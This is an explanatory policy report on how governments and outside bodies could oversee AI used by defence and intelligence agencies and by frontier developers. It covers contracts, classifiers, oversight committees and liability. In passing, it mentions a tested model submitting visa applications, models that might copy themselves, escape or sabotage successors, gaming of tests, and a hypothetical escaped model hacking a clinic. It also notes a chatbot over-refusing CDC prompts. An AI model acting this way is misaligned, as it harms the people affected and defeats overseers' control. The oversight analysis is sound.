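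In her March ruling, quoted by California Insider, Lin declined to settle the policy dispute and said that choosing an AI product was the Pentagon's prerogative. Congress has started to act, but cautiously. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires a standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models and guidelines for buying future ones. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes an October bill that would create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. Draft defence legislation for the coming year would also stop the Pentagon from designating an American company a supply-chain risk merely for declining contract terms. This would protect a vendor's right to refuse without settling which uses are acceptable.

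### Can the vendor's software enforce the limit?

OpenAI relies less on its contract than on what it calls its safety stack. It says the Pentagon can reach its models only through the cloud, that OpenAI runs and updates the classifiers (programs that detect prohibited requests), and that staff with security clearances stay involved. Unlike a lawsuit, a classifier can block a request before anyone acts on the answer. Cloud-only access also makes it hard to use the model in a drone that must keep working after it loses its connection.

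Anthropic had much less control. Its version of Claude for national security users included a monitor that scored the risk of each prompt, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the monitor couldn't block anything. Anthropic's two limits existed only in the contract. If OpenAI's description is accurate, OpenAI's agreement may give it more practical power to prevent misuse than Anthropic had, even though the wording is weaker.

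Classifiers are not a reliable safeguard, partly because they can screen the content of a request but usually not its purpose. An analyst who asks a model to summarise a set of phone records might be investigating a foreign spy with a warrant or watching a journalist without one. Blocking both would obstruct legitimate work. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

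It is also unclear whether the contract or the software prevails if the safety stack blocks something lawful. Hegseth's memo suggests the contract does, and NSPM-11 bars vendors from disabling or materially changing, without approval, systems the military depends on. Under the Washington ruling, the ability to block lawful requests can make the vendor a supply-chain risk. A more effective safeguard therefore gives the Pentagon more reason to demand its removal. Altman told employees he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to tolerate the safety stack even if it annoyed officials, but he expected at least one competitor to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted.

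Technical controls work best when the government wants them too. If a vendor and an agency agree on a ban, they can use software to catch mistakes and rogue employees, but the software offers much less protection against a deliberate decision by the agency's leaders.

### One clause, word by word

Each qualifier in OpenAI's amendment leaves a gap in its ban on domestic surveillance. As Tillipman quotes it, the amendment does not allow the system to be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". It begins with "consistent with applicable laws" and names the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978.

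The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" could mean that the ban reflects the law, or it could limit the ban to surveillance that is already unlawful, in which case the ban adds almost nothing. Tillipman leans towards the second reading, because the rest of the agreement defines its limits through laws and policies that the government interprets. OpenAI says the contract refers to those laws as they exist today. That might protect against later amendments, but the government can still change how it interprets the existing laws.

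An accompanying sentence in the amendment supports the first reading. It records the Pentagon's understanding that the ban covers deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers. Agencies have argued that they can lawfully buy such data without a warrant, so a ban on using it would be stricter than their reading of the law. This provision is the most valuable part of the amendment, but it is hard to reconcile with a general permission for any lawful use.

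**"Intentionally"** raises a different problem. Suppose an analyst asks the model to search a million intercepted messages for the contacts of a foreign arms dealer, and it returns profiles of 40 Americans. The agency could say that nobody intentionally used the system for domestic surveillance, because the analyst meant to investigate the dealer. If the analyst then asked for everything about one of the 40, the intention would be clearer, but the agency could still call the search part of the foreign investigation. American surveillance law has a similar weakness, since a ban on intentionally targeting Americans doesn't prevent agencies from collecting their messages incidentally. The companion sentence has the same problem because it uses the word "deliberate".

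The language OpenAI disclosed does not define "domestic surveillance". The term could mean watching people inside the United States or watching Americans anywhere. It may or may not include analysing records that another agency collected years ago.

"U.S. persons and nationals" normally means citizens, permanent residents and certain others with a formal tie to the country, so the ban would probably not protect a foreign student in Boston. Rosen notes that neither OpenAI's agreement nor Anthropic's prohibits mass surveillance of foreigners, which matters to allies whose citizens' messages American agencies may collect.

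A better clause would base its requirements on what the system produces. It could require the agency to log every output that identifies an American, whatever the analyst intended, and to get approval before anyone used it. Such a clause would be easier to audit, but somebody outside the agency would still need access to the logs.

### How European armies buy

European governments may be subject to terms that others negotiated. Rosen points out that the British defence ministry gets Anthropic's models mainly through Palantir, so a dispute in Washington could disrupt a British system. The EU's procurement rules, which no longer bind Britain, do little to prevent this because they mainly govern how a state chooses a supplier.

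The EU's defence procurement directive, Directive 2009/81/EC, applies to larger contracts for military equipment and for security purchases that involve classified information. The buyer must normally advertise the contract and treat bidders equally, but it can negotiate with them and require them to protect secrets and guarantee supplies in a crisis. An army could use the supply requirement to stop an AI vendor from withdrawing a model at short notice. The directive excludes contracts for intelligence activities, sales between governments and some joint research. It contains no rules on what an army may do with the AI it buys.

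States can go further under Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets them withhold information if they consider its disclosure contrary to their essential security interests. It also lets them take measures they consider necessary to protect those interests in the production of or trade in arms. A state may rely on the article to award a contract without a European tender.

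The words "it considers" suggest wide discretion, but the EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the article strictly. In 2008 it ruled against Italy, which had bought helicopters for both civilian and military use directly from one Italian manufacturer for years. In a 2012 Finnish case, it held that equipment with similar civilian uses qualifies for the arms exception only if its own characteristics make it specifically military. An ordinary commercial language model would probably fail that test, though a version rebuilt to guide missiles might pass. A state could still try to invoke the article's secrecy provision for the ordinary model, but it would have to show why a tender with security safeguards was not enough.

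These rules can make a purchase public, because an army that follows them usually publishes a notice, but they do little to control how the system is used. The directive gives legal remedies mainly to companies that wanted the contract, and a losing bidder has no particular reason to care whether the winning system misidentifies people.

The EU's model contract clauses for civilian AI work differently. A network of public buyers supported by the European Commission produced them, and an updated version appeared in March 2025. The clauses for high-risk systems require the supplier to manage risks, document the training data, keep logs, allow human oversight and help the buyer explain individual decisions. The buyer can also audit the supplier. A lighter set of clauses covers other systems.

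If the city with the fraud score bought its tool instead of building it, it could use these clauses to demand such protections now, before the AI Act's high-risk duties begin. The clauses are voluntary, and a claimant who lost a benefit could not normally sue under them, a weakness they share with the American contracts. But they supplement a law that will apply whether or not the city enforces its contract, and most military and intelligence AI is not covered by an equivalent law.

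The United States is preparing model terms for intelligence agencies as well. According to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), the defence act for fiscal year 2026 orders terms on data rights, less dependence on proprietary information and more competition between suppliers. These terms won't be mandatory either, and they do more to protect agencies from their suppliers than to protect the public.

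A European defence ministry could include the logging and audit clauses in a purchasing contract without accepting the rest of the AI Act's duties. It would then know much more about how its systems behave, but the contract alone would not give anyone outside the ministry a right to see the results.

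## Who could check AI that security agencies use?

Logs of a military AI system protect few people if only the ministry that runs the system can read them. Many democracies already have an oversight body, an institution outside the chain of command that may inspect secret activity and report on it or stop it. Five tests help to show whether such a body could check an agency's AI:

- **Access to secrets:** can it examine the model, the training data and the records of use without letting the agency choose what it sees?
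- **Technical staff:** does it have people who could work out for themselves how often the model is wrong?
- **Power to stop a use:** must the agency obey if the body objects?
- **Independence:** can the agency, or the politicians who direct it, dismiss the overseers or leave their posts empty?
- **Freedom to publish:** can it tell the public what it found, apart from genuine secrets?

An oversight body needs access to the AI system above all, because it can't assess the system without it. A body that can only advise may still change an agency's behaviour, particularly if it can publish its advice.

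### Two Dutch committees

The Netherlands divides oversight of its civilian (AIVD) and military (MIVD) intelligence services between two bodies. Before the services can hack, wiretap or use a similar power, the TIB, a small review board, makes a binding decision on whether the minister's permission is lawful. The CTIVD, a review committee, examines what the services do. According to its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025*, the committee can look directly into the services' systems, question staff under oath and bring in outside experts.

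The CTIVD's power to stop the services is less consistent. In 2020 its oversight department advised them to destroy several bulk datasets, which are large collections of data mostly about people whom the services are not investigating and never will. The cabinet refused because the datasets had operational value, although the Dutch government's *Toezichtsverslagen AIVD en MIVD* (2022) calls this a rare exception. The campaign group Bits of Freedom then complained to the CTIVD's separate complaints department, which can issue binding decisions. In June 2022, CTIVD (2022) announced that the services had to destroy all five datasets in the complaint, and the cabinet complied. According to EDRi's *Hooray! Bits of Freedom freed the data of millions of people* (2022), this was the first time the department had used its binding power since receiving it four years earlier.

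The government had ignored the committee's advice but obeyed its order, which is fairly strong evidence that the third test matters. In a later letter, however, the CTIVD (2022) confirmed that the services did not have to undo past processing of the data. If they had trained a model on the data, they might have been able to keep the model despite the order.

In September 2025, the CTIVD announced an exploratory study of AI and automated data analysis. It aims to map what the services use and estimate the risks, especially to citizens' rights and freedoms, and then decide whether to investigate further. The committee reviews only whether the services act lawfully, and leaves ministers, parliament and the national audit office to judge whether the services' work is effective. It might therefore examine a model that wrongly flags people, because of the Dutch rules on accurate data and trustworthy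 models, but not one that identifies the wrong ship half the time.

The committee's most relevant findings so far are about the data such models would use. CTIVD's *Toezichtrapport over verwerking van bulkdatasets door de AIVD en MIVD* (2026), published without a secret version, concluded that several important safeguards for bulk data were not in order. Staff could see restricted data without authorisation, and the records of who had looked at what were inadequate. The committee warned that AI could make bulk data both more useful and more intrusive.

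In the Dutch government's *Aanbieding beleidsreactie CTIVD rapport nr. 84 over verwerking van bulkdatasets* (2026), ministers accepted most of the CTIVD's recommendations. They agreed to improve the logs and to study ways of tracing each piece of data from its source to its final use, which would also help anyone auditing a model. But they rejected a framework for deciding when to assess several datasets together, arguing that it would probably subject fairly harmless datasets to much stricter rules. This could matter a good deal for AI, because a model can combine sources that reveal little separately.

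Interior minister Heerma (2026) and the defence minister acknowledged in an August reply to parliament that the CTIVD had found similar shortcomings before. They also wrote that the services build many of their operational systems themselves. These systems have no outside vendor, so the CTIVD may be the only outside body that ever examines them.

The government plans to merge the two bodies into one that does both prior and continuous review, and both bodies want it to have binding powers. But a temporary law in force since July 2024 already removes some prior checks. It lets the head of a service approve certain preparations for hacking without the TIB, though the CTIVD can intervene afterwards with binding effect. Rathenau Instituut's *Veiligheid en grondrechten in balans* (2026) points out that the same law, the model for the permanent one, also drops the TIB's check on automated analysis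 of one type of bulk data. The Netherlands may therefore make it easier for the services to start using an AI system, even as it gives their overseer more power to stop one already in use.

### Britain, Canada and Norway

Three other countries have well-established oversight bodies. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner leads a group of senior judges and inspectors. Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) can review national security work in any federal department. Norway's EOS Committee oversees the intelligence and security services on behalf of parliament.

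| Test | Investigatory Powers Commissioner | NSIRA | EOS Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to secrets | Agencies must provide whatever it needs | Everything except cabinet confidences | Broad, with special limits for the most sensitive foreign intelligence |
| Technical staff | Inspectors and a technology advisory panel | In-house technical team | Technology unit in its secretariat |
| Power to stop a use | Judges can refuse a warrant | None; it makes recommendations | Cannot give orders, but can ask a court to end some bulk surveillance |
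| Independence | The prime minister appoints judges for fixed terms | The government appoints members for fixed terms | Parliament elects members, who may not be sitting politicians |
| Freedom to publish | Annual report; the prime minister can withhold parts | Public versions without secrets | Unclassified reports to parliament |

Of the oversight bodies, Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) has the most direct assignment on AI. Its *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025) was still in progress in December 2025. NSIRA can consider whether an agency's conduct was reasonable and necessary as well as lawful, so it could ask whether anyone tested a model properly. It could not make the agency stop using a model that hadn't been properly tested.

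The British judges have that power, but they use it on warrants. If GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, wants to intercept messages and rank them with a new model, a judge can refuse permission to intercept, and inspectors can later examine how GCHQ handled the messages. If GCHQ applies the same model to satellite images that it obtained without a warrant, the judge may have nothing to approve. The EOS Committee's ability to go to court is similarly tied to the collection of communications.

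These bodies were mostly built to protect privacy, so their strongest powers apply when an agency collects information about people. The European Court of Human Rights also focused on privacy when it demanded independent supervision of bulk interception. Few of the rules require an overseer to check whether a system that suggests targets makes errors such as mistaking a bus for a missile launcher.

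### American overseers

The United States has more of these bodies than most countries, but they are easier to weaken. Inspectors general work inside departments and agencies, investigate waste and misconduct, and report to both Congress and the agency's head. They have security clearances and can employ technical auditors, but they can't order an agency to stop using a system. The defence secretary and the CIA director can also block an investigation to protect national security, provided they tell Congress.

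Congress has already required inspectors general to examine AI. The intelligence act for fiscal year 2023 required the audit reported in the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy’s Integration* (2024). The audit found that the Energy Department had met one of the two requirements for which it was mainly responsible, and that it could not meet most of the act's other 11 until the director of national intelligence acted. A similar audit by the DOJ Office of the Inspector General covered the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration's intelligence office. Ten of 15 provisions depended on the intelligence director. Of the remaining five, the FBI had completed three and the Drug Enforcement Administration four.

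These audits mainly measured agencies' progress on policies, plans and reports for adopting AI, so an agency could have done well in them with a model that didn't work. Inspectors general have also lost some protection. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge later found that he had broken the law by not notifying Congress first, but did not reinstate those who sued.

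Congressional committees have the broadest powers, because they can demand briefings, withhold money and change the law. Blocking a programme altogether normally takes a vote of both chambers and the president's signature. Committees also have limited technical expertise. In December 2024 a House task force called for "robust oversight" of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy, and The Washington Times (2024) reports that it urged hearings designed for lawmakers who are not AI experts. Interest has grown since then, but committees still need staff who can test a model. About a tenth of the House intelligence committee's recent review of the 9/11 commission report concerned AI, according to Gizmodo's *The House Intelligence Committee’s Latest 9/11 Report Has a Lot (and Nothing)*, and an intelligence bill before the US Congress, S. 4615, devotes a title to the subject.

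The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court can refuse the government permission to collect communications, and its members are federal judges the president can't dismiss. It usually hears only the government's side, though it can appoint outside advisers, including technical ones. Its authority comes from surveillance law, so it might question how a model searches intercepted messages but wouldn't review a model that picks targets from drone video.

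The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board came closer to being a general reviewer. This five-member board examines how counterterrorism programmes affect privacy and civil liberties, and in July 2024 it held a public forum on AI in such programmes. On 27 January 2025 the president removed its three Democratic members, including the computer scientist Edward Felten. That left one member, and the board needs three to open new projects or adopt reports. In May a judge ruled that two of the removals were unlawful, but an appeals court put that ruling on hold in July.

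A body can therefore keep all its legal powers and still be unable to use them. In the Netherlands, the CTIVD's complaints department, the one that can order the services to destroy data, also could not make decisions for part of 2025, for the more ordinary reason that a member had left.

### What nuclear plants and aircraft can teach

Governments have sometimes set up outside bodies to check their own dangerous equipment, and two of these are closer models for AI safety than any privacy board. The first is the US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. Congress created it in 1988 after years of concern about ageing nuclear weapons plants, where the Energy Department had largely supervised itself. The board's remit includes Pantex in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons.

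The board has five seats for nuclear safety experts, and no more than three members may belong to the same party. Its engineers can enter the plants, and some work at the main sites permanently. It can hold hearings and issue subpoenas, but it can't fine anyone or close a plant. Its main tool is a public recommendation, which the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject. If the board sees an imminent or severe danger, it also sends its recommendation to the president.

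This has been enough to change the department's behaviour. When weapons production stopped at the end of the Cold War, plants were left with plutonium and other materials in unstable forms. A recommendation in 1994 led the department to draw up a programme to make them safe, and another in 1995 led it to build safety planning into all hazardous work. The inspectors' regular reports are public, although many of the sites handle some of the country's most closely guarded secrets.

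In 2018 the department issued an order that limited the board's access to people, documents and sites. Congress responded the following year by strengthening the board's legal right of access. The board had an independent legal basis and allies in Congress, which an internal testing office would probably have lacked. But it depends on presidential appointments, so a president could disable it by leaving seats empty.

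Britain created its Military Aviation Authority in response to the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance plane. On 2 September 2006 the plane caught fire after refuelling in the air over Afghanistan, probably because fuel reached a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led an inquiry and reported in October 2009 that the Ministry of Defence and its contractors had already produced a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that an aircraft is safe to fly. They had missed the danger because they assumed that a plane with such a long record was safe anyway. He also criticised years of pressure to cut costs.

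The new authority opened in April 2010. It writes the rules for military flying, certifies aircraft, audits the organisations that operate and maintain them, and can restrict or withdraw their approvals. Named senior officers are now personally accountable for the risk to life from the flying they oversee. Unlike a commander who is simply held responsible for an AI system, these officers have an outside standard to meet and a regulator who can check the evidence.

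Since 2015 the authority has been part of the Defence Safety Authority, which is separate from the operational chain of command but still inside the ministry. Serving officers work there and may later return to the forces they regulated. The American board is more independent and publishes more, but the British authority has more power to stop a use, since an organisation generally can't do the work without its approval. It is hard to say how many accidents either has prevented, because the worst ones were already rare.

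Nimrod's history suggests that an agency could fill in every form in an AI risk assessment and still be wrong, particularly if the people completing it have orders to adopt the technology quickly. The Nimrod programme lacked someone with the expertise and authority to reject the safety case.

Both approaches would need changes for AI. Nuclear plants are few and hard to hide, while an intelligence agency can create a new version of a model in an afternoon. An AI safety board would have to focus on the most dangerous uses and decide which updates require a new test. The aviation authority already makes similar decisions about design changes to military aircraft. It can examine AI that flies a British drone, but a desktop program that proposes targets for the drone is probably outside its remit.

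### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

International law could set a standard for these systems even where national oversight is weak. States discuss autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. Its review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Instead, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), a group of government experts will draft an international instrument during 2027 and 2028. States will decide whether to make it binding only at the end of that process.

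The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but that majority could not prevail under the consensus rule. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes the result as watered down. The conference's Swiss president called it a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate.

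The Swiss view has some merit, since the experts now have to write a text after more than ten years of discussion. Their text may still do little for oversight. The convention has no inspectorate, and unless negotiators added one, even a binding protocol would rely mostly on each state to check its own weapons. According to JURIST's summary, UN guidance defines autonomous weapons much as the Pentagon does, so a model that only proposes targets to an officer would not count as one.

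### Would outside checks make a country less safe?

Agencies worry first about leaks. Each extra person who knows how a targeting system fails could reveal it, and a foreign service might find a small oversight office easier to penetrate than the agency itself. The risk is real, but overseers are few compared with the officials who already have access, and they can also find weaknesses in how agencies keep secrets. In October 2023, Dutch police arrested two people who worked for the government's national counterterrorism coordinator on suspicion of leaking state secrets. The CTIVD, an oversight body, then investigated how the intelligence services had protected their information. It found that the AIVD had not made routine checks on a certificate required for access to internationally classified material, and that the MIVD was using a system without security accreditation.

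Delay is a more practical problem, since an officer can't wait for a committee while a missile is in the air. An AI safety check would normally avoid this by approving a system before deployment and leaving individual decisions to the officer. Emergencies that can't wait for prior approval need another solution. In Britain a minister can issue an urgent surveillance warrant at once, and a judge must review it within three working days. Dutch law has a similar procedure, but in 2024 the two committees complained that most cases in the previous six months had not reached the TIB as promptly as the law required. They warned that the longer the services waited, the harder it became to destroy everything they had collected if the TIB ruled against them. An urgent exception for AI would therefore need a fixed deadline, after which the agency had to switch the system off.

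A third objection is that publishing a weapon's faults could weaken deterrence. If an overseer reported that a drone's target recognition fails in fog, an enemy would attack in fog, and even a vague public warning could make a force look weaker. The Dutch report on bulk data shows that an overseer can describe serious failings inside intelligence services without a secret annex, but it is only a partial precedent for weapons, because knowing about poor access controls helps an enemy less than knowing the conditions in which a weapon fails. For weapons, an overseer could publish how many systems it had tested, how many it had rejected and whether the ministry had followed its advice, and keep the technical faults secret. Some secrecy about performance is probably unavoidable, but it is a reason to limit only what the public sees. The overseer should still see the faults, because a drone that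 fails in fog is a poor deterrent once an enemy discovers this on its own.

The hardest objection to answer is capture, in which overseers gradually adopt the agency's view. They depend on its staff to explain the systems, often share their background and can rarely discuss doubts with anyone outside. The CTIVD holds early discussions with the services, meets their chief information officers every quarter and helps to train their staff. This can prevent mistakes, but it also gives the committee a reason to avoid confrontation. So far it has been willing to disagree. In February 2025 it told parliament that certain cybersecurity partnerships between the services and private companies were unlawful. The ministers continued to insist that the partnerships were legal, but the services promised rules for them by early 2026.

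Fixed terms, a separate budget and limits on moving between the agency and the overseer would reduce the risk of capture. Publishing the overseer's findings also helps, because outsiders can notice if it never finds anything wrong. None of these measures fully replaces technical skill, because an overseer that can run its own tests needs to take much less on trust. But agencies and AI companies are also trying to hire the people who can run those tests.

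## Who could check AI that companies keep to themselves?

Intelligence services usually have at least one outside overseer with a legal right to inspect them, but most AI companies have none for the models they keep in-house. California and New York will receive summaries, and no federal statute goes further. The EU AI Office's powers depend on whether such a model counts as being on the market, which is unsettled. An outside check would therefore need a new institution or a new power for an existing one.

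The table compares seven candidates. The rows on inspectors and licences describe the American nuclear industry, because no AI developer in the United States or Europe is subject to either yet.

| Candidate | What triggers it | What it sees | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testers | In the US and Britain, the company's consent; in the EU, a model on the market | The model or documents the company supplies | Nothing in the US or Britain; access, changes and fines in the EU |
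| Outside auditors | A contract or a statute | Whatever the contract or statute opens to them | Usually nothing |
| Resident inspectors | The plant operates | Daily work, logs and live data | Access; the regulator behind them can order a shutdown |
| Licensing | Someone plans to build or operate a reactor | Everything the applicant must submit | The work can't start without approval |
| Incident reports | Something goes wrong and the company notices | The company's account | Depends on whether officials can investigate |
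| Whistleblowers | An insider decides to speak | What that person knows | Nothing directly |
| Courts | Someone suffers harm and sues | Internal documents relevant to the case | Compensation, and sometimes an order to stop |

### Testers, auditors and inspectors

Government testers have technical skills that most regulators lack. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, and Britain's AI Security Institute examine models by agreement with developers. But a developer can decline, or offer only the model it plans to sell. Review under President Trump's order of June 2026 is also voluntary. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that national security agencies could get early access to the models with the strongest hacking abilities, but could not approve or block a launch.

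Outsiders also know little about how these reviews work. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), organised in September by the American advocacy group ARI, asked the White House to publish its review framework so that Congress could use it when writing legislation.

A company can hire an auditor much faster than a legislature can create a regulator, though the auditor depends on the company for access. METR examined Anthropic's research in unusual depth, but only at the company's invitation, and Anthropic decided which evidence readers could see. A legal duty to hire an auditor doesn't fully solve the problem. The annual audits in Illinois, for example, will check whether a company followed its own procedures, so a company with poor procedures could pass.

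Resident inspectors depend much less on what a company chooses to show them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed its own staff at power plants since the late 1970s. They watch the work, read the logs and report to the commission, which limits how long each inspector stays at one plant. An inspector at an AI company might notice a model that appears in no report, or see that staff had given a model new tools every week since it was assessed. But walking around an AI laboratory reveals little, so the inspector would need direct access to the company's computer records. The programme could be small because there are few leading developers, but it would need people those developers also want to hire.

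Licensing is the only one of the seven that always applies before the dangerous activity begins. It also doesn't depend on a sale. An American university needs a licence to run a small research reactor even though it sells no electricity. An AI licensing system could require companies to get permission before a very large training run, or before staff start using the finished model. But regulators know far more about what makes a reactor safe than about what makes a model safe. Licensing would also give officials great power over each company, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows how they might use it against a company they dislike.

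### Incident reports and whistleblowers

The state laws require incident reports, but their definitions of an incident probably would not have covered the break-ins of 2026. In October the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, tried to fill this gap. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, the task force told companies to disclose and immediately fix any rogue behaviour.

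The task force also plans an early-warning system for breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get around a model's safeguards), according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate late notification. But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that didn't report an incident.

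Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, says voluntary reports have proved insufficient. He wants mandatory reporting, with the ability to investigate serious incidents. Investigation matters because a company's first account may be wrong or incomplete. After a plane crash, for example, the US National Transportation Safety Board can demand evidence from the airline and publish its own finding on the cause, although it can't fine anyone.

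Incident reports don't cover a system that seems to work normally. Kwon and Casper therefore consider whistleblower protection essential, since insiders may be the only reliable source of information. They acknowledge that this protection helps only if an employee recognises the problem, knows that it matters to a regulator and accepts the risk to their career.

Companies can raise that risk without dismissing anyone. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take away shares that departing staff had already earned if they refused to promise never to criticise the company. It dropped the terms after journalists revealed them.

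California's protections cover only certain safety staff. The EU's are broader, because since August 2026 its whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. The directive protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe that their information was true and that the rules applied, which should help while lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models kept in-house. But an engineer who reports a dangerous practice they know is legal gets much less protection.

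### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, for which the December deadlines list SpaceX. The two-page accord commits them to four layers of control, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises:

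- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

The accord contained no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

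The White House's accord with the AI industry is not legally binding. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The accord might still have some indirect legal force, since a company could be sued for falsely telling investors that it had an independent auditor. But a company that openly withdrew from the accord would probably face only criticism.

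The accord is less clear about whether it covers internal use. The controls must operate "during training and deployment", so a company should monitor a model before anyone outside can use it. In this respect, the accord is broader than most product law. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes a further promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which would apply if a model broke into a system during testing.

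The four layers don't explicitly mention internal use. California and New York define deployment as making a model available to a third party, and a company that used their definition could exclude the months when only its own staff use a finished model. Nobody has the authority to reject that reading, even though it would be hard to reconcile with the promise about hacking.

The auditor's task is also narrow. The auditor assesses whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do, so an auditor could truthfully report that a weak control works as designed.

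The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) had already recorded voluntary commitments by leading developers to have both staff and outsiders try to break their most powerful models. Those commitments were meant to last until regulation covered the same issues. The 2026 accord adds board oversight and deadlines, but it also leaves legislation for later.

### Proposals for governing internal deployment

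Stix and colleagues would start with the company itself, extending its safety policy from public releases to internal use and restricting who may use a model and for what. A dedicated team would carry out the policy, and an oversight board would approve the most sensitive uses. The company would also share selected information with the government and plan with it for emergencies. They offer these proposals only as a first blueprint. A developer could adopt most of them without a new law, but they rely heavily on companies' goodwill.

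In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, a 2025 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Acharya and Delaney worry as much about attacks on AI companies as about the companies' own conduct. A model months ahead of anything on sale is a prime target for foreign spies. Like Stix and colleagues, they fear that a model might copy itself or sabotage its successor. They want the US government to evaluate more internal models and, in return, to share intelligence about threats to help companies defend themselves.

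That exchange gives developers a reason to cooperate, which the state laws mostly don't. But it could have models checked by agencies that also want to use them. Acharya and Delaney also want the industry to learn from the strict security of nuclear and biological research. Kwon and Casper point out that such security requires a large investment and slows deployment, so a company racing its competitors will be tempted to skip it.

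Kwon and Casper set out a range of options. One would apply duties according to what a system does, for example if the company relies on the system's work or if the system has access to sensitive infrastructure. Calling the system "research" would then not exempt it, but regulators would depend on the company's description of how it used the system.

A limit on the total computing power a company may use to run a model before it has to comply would be easier to verify, but it would be a cruder measure of risk. Thousands of copies of a harmless scheduling assistant might exceed the limit, while a few copies of an excellent hacking model stayed below it.

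Regulators could also order a new assessment whenever tests revealed a dangerous ability, though companies might train models to do well on the tests. Continuous logging and regular inspections would suit systems that change every day, but they would be expensive and require people with the expertise to understand the records.

As penalties, Kwon and Casper suggest fines that grow with revenue, personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal systems, and a ban on releasing products until the company complies with the rules on internal systems. The ban would hurt a company even if the model in question had no customers, since nearly every large developer sells other products. They concede that no penalty works unless someone discovers the violation.

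### What general law already reaches

A developer can also break laws that have nothing to do with AI. Suppose a model under test in California escapes onto the internet, breaks into a German clinic's computers and shuts down its appointment system. The shutdown delays a patient's operation, and the patient suffers lasting harm.

**Computer-crime law** usually depends on what a person intended. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. A model can't be a defendant, and engineers who believed they were running a simulation did not intend to enter a clinic's network. Prosecutors would have a better case if staff had realised what was happening and let the test continue.

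The same statute lets victims sue, for example if they lose at least $5,000 in a year. But it rules out claims for negligent software design, which may be the claim the clinic wants to make.

**Negligence** law fits the case better. The patient would have to show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the injury. The company could be liable even though it never sold the model. In an American lawsuit, the patient's lawyers could also demand internal documents about the test, and might see more than any regulator has. Claims for purely financial losses are harder to win, so the clinic could struggle even if the patient succeeded.

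Following industry standards doesn't necessarily protect a company either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because their boats lacked working radios, even though most of the industry didn't provide them. A claimant could use the minimum standards that companies write under the White House Accord to help show what reasonable care requires, but a court could still decide that those standards were too low.

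The new **EU Product Liability Directive** goes further because an injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. It treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market or go into service after 9 December 2026. A company that makes a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer. The first use of a product in the EU as part of a commercial activity can count as putting it into service, so the directive could cover a model used only by the developer's staff in Dublin. Only individuals can claim, so the patient might have a claim but the clinic would not. The directive also excludes damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes.

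A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. The usual example is the theft of an unfinished product from a factory. Gori asks whether it is enough for a company whose AI escapes to say it didn't want that to happen, or whether someone should examine what the company did to prevent it.

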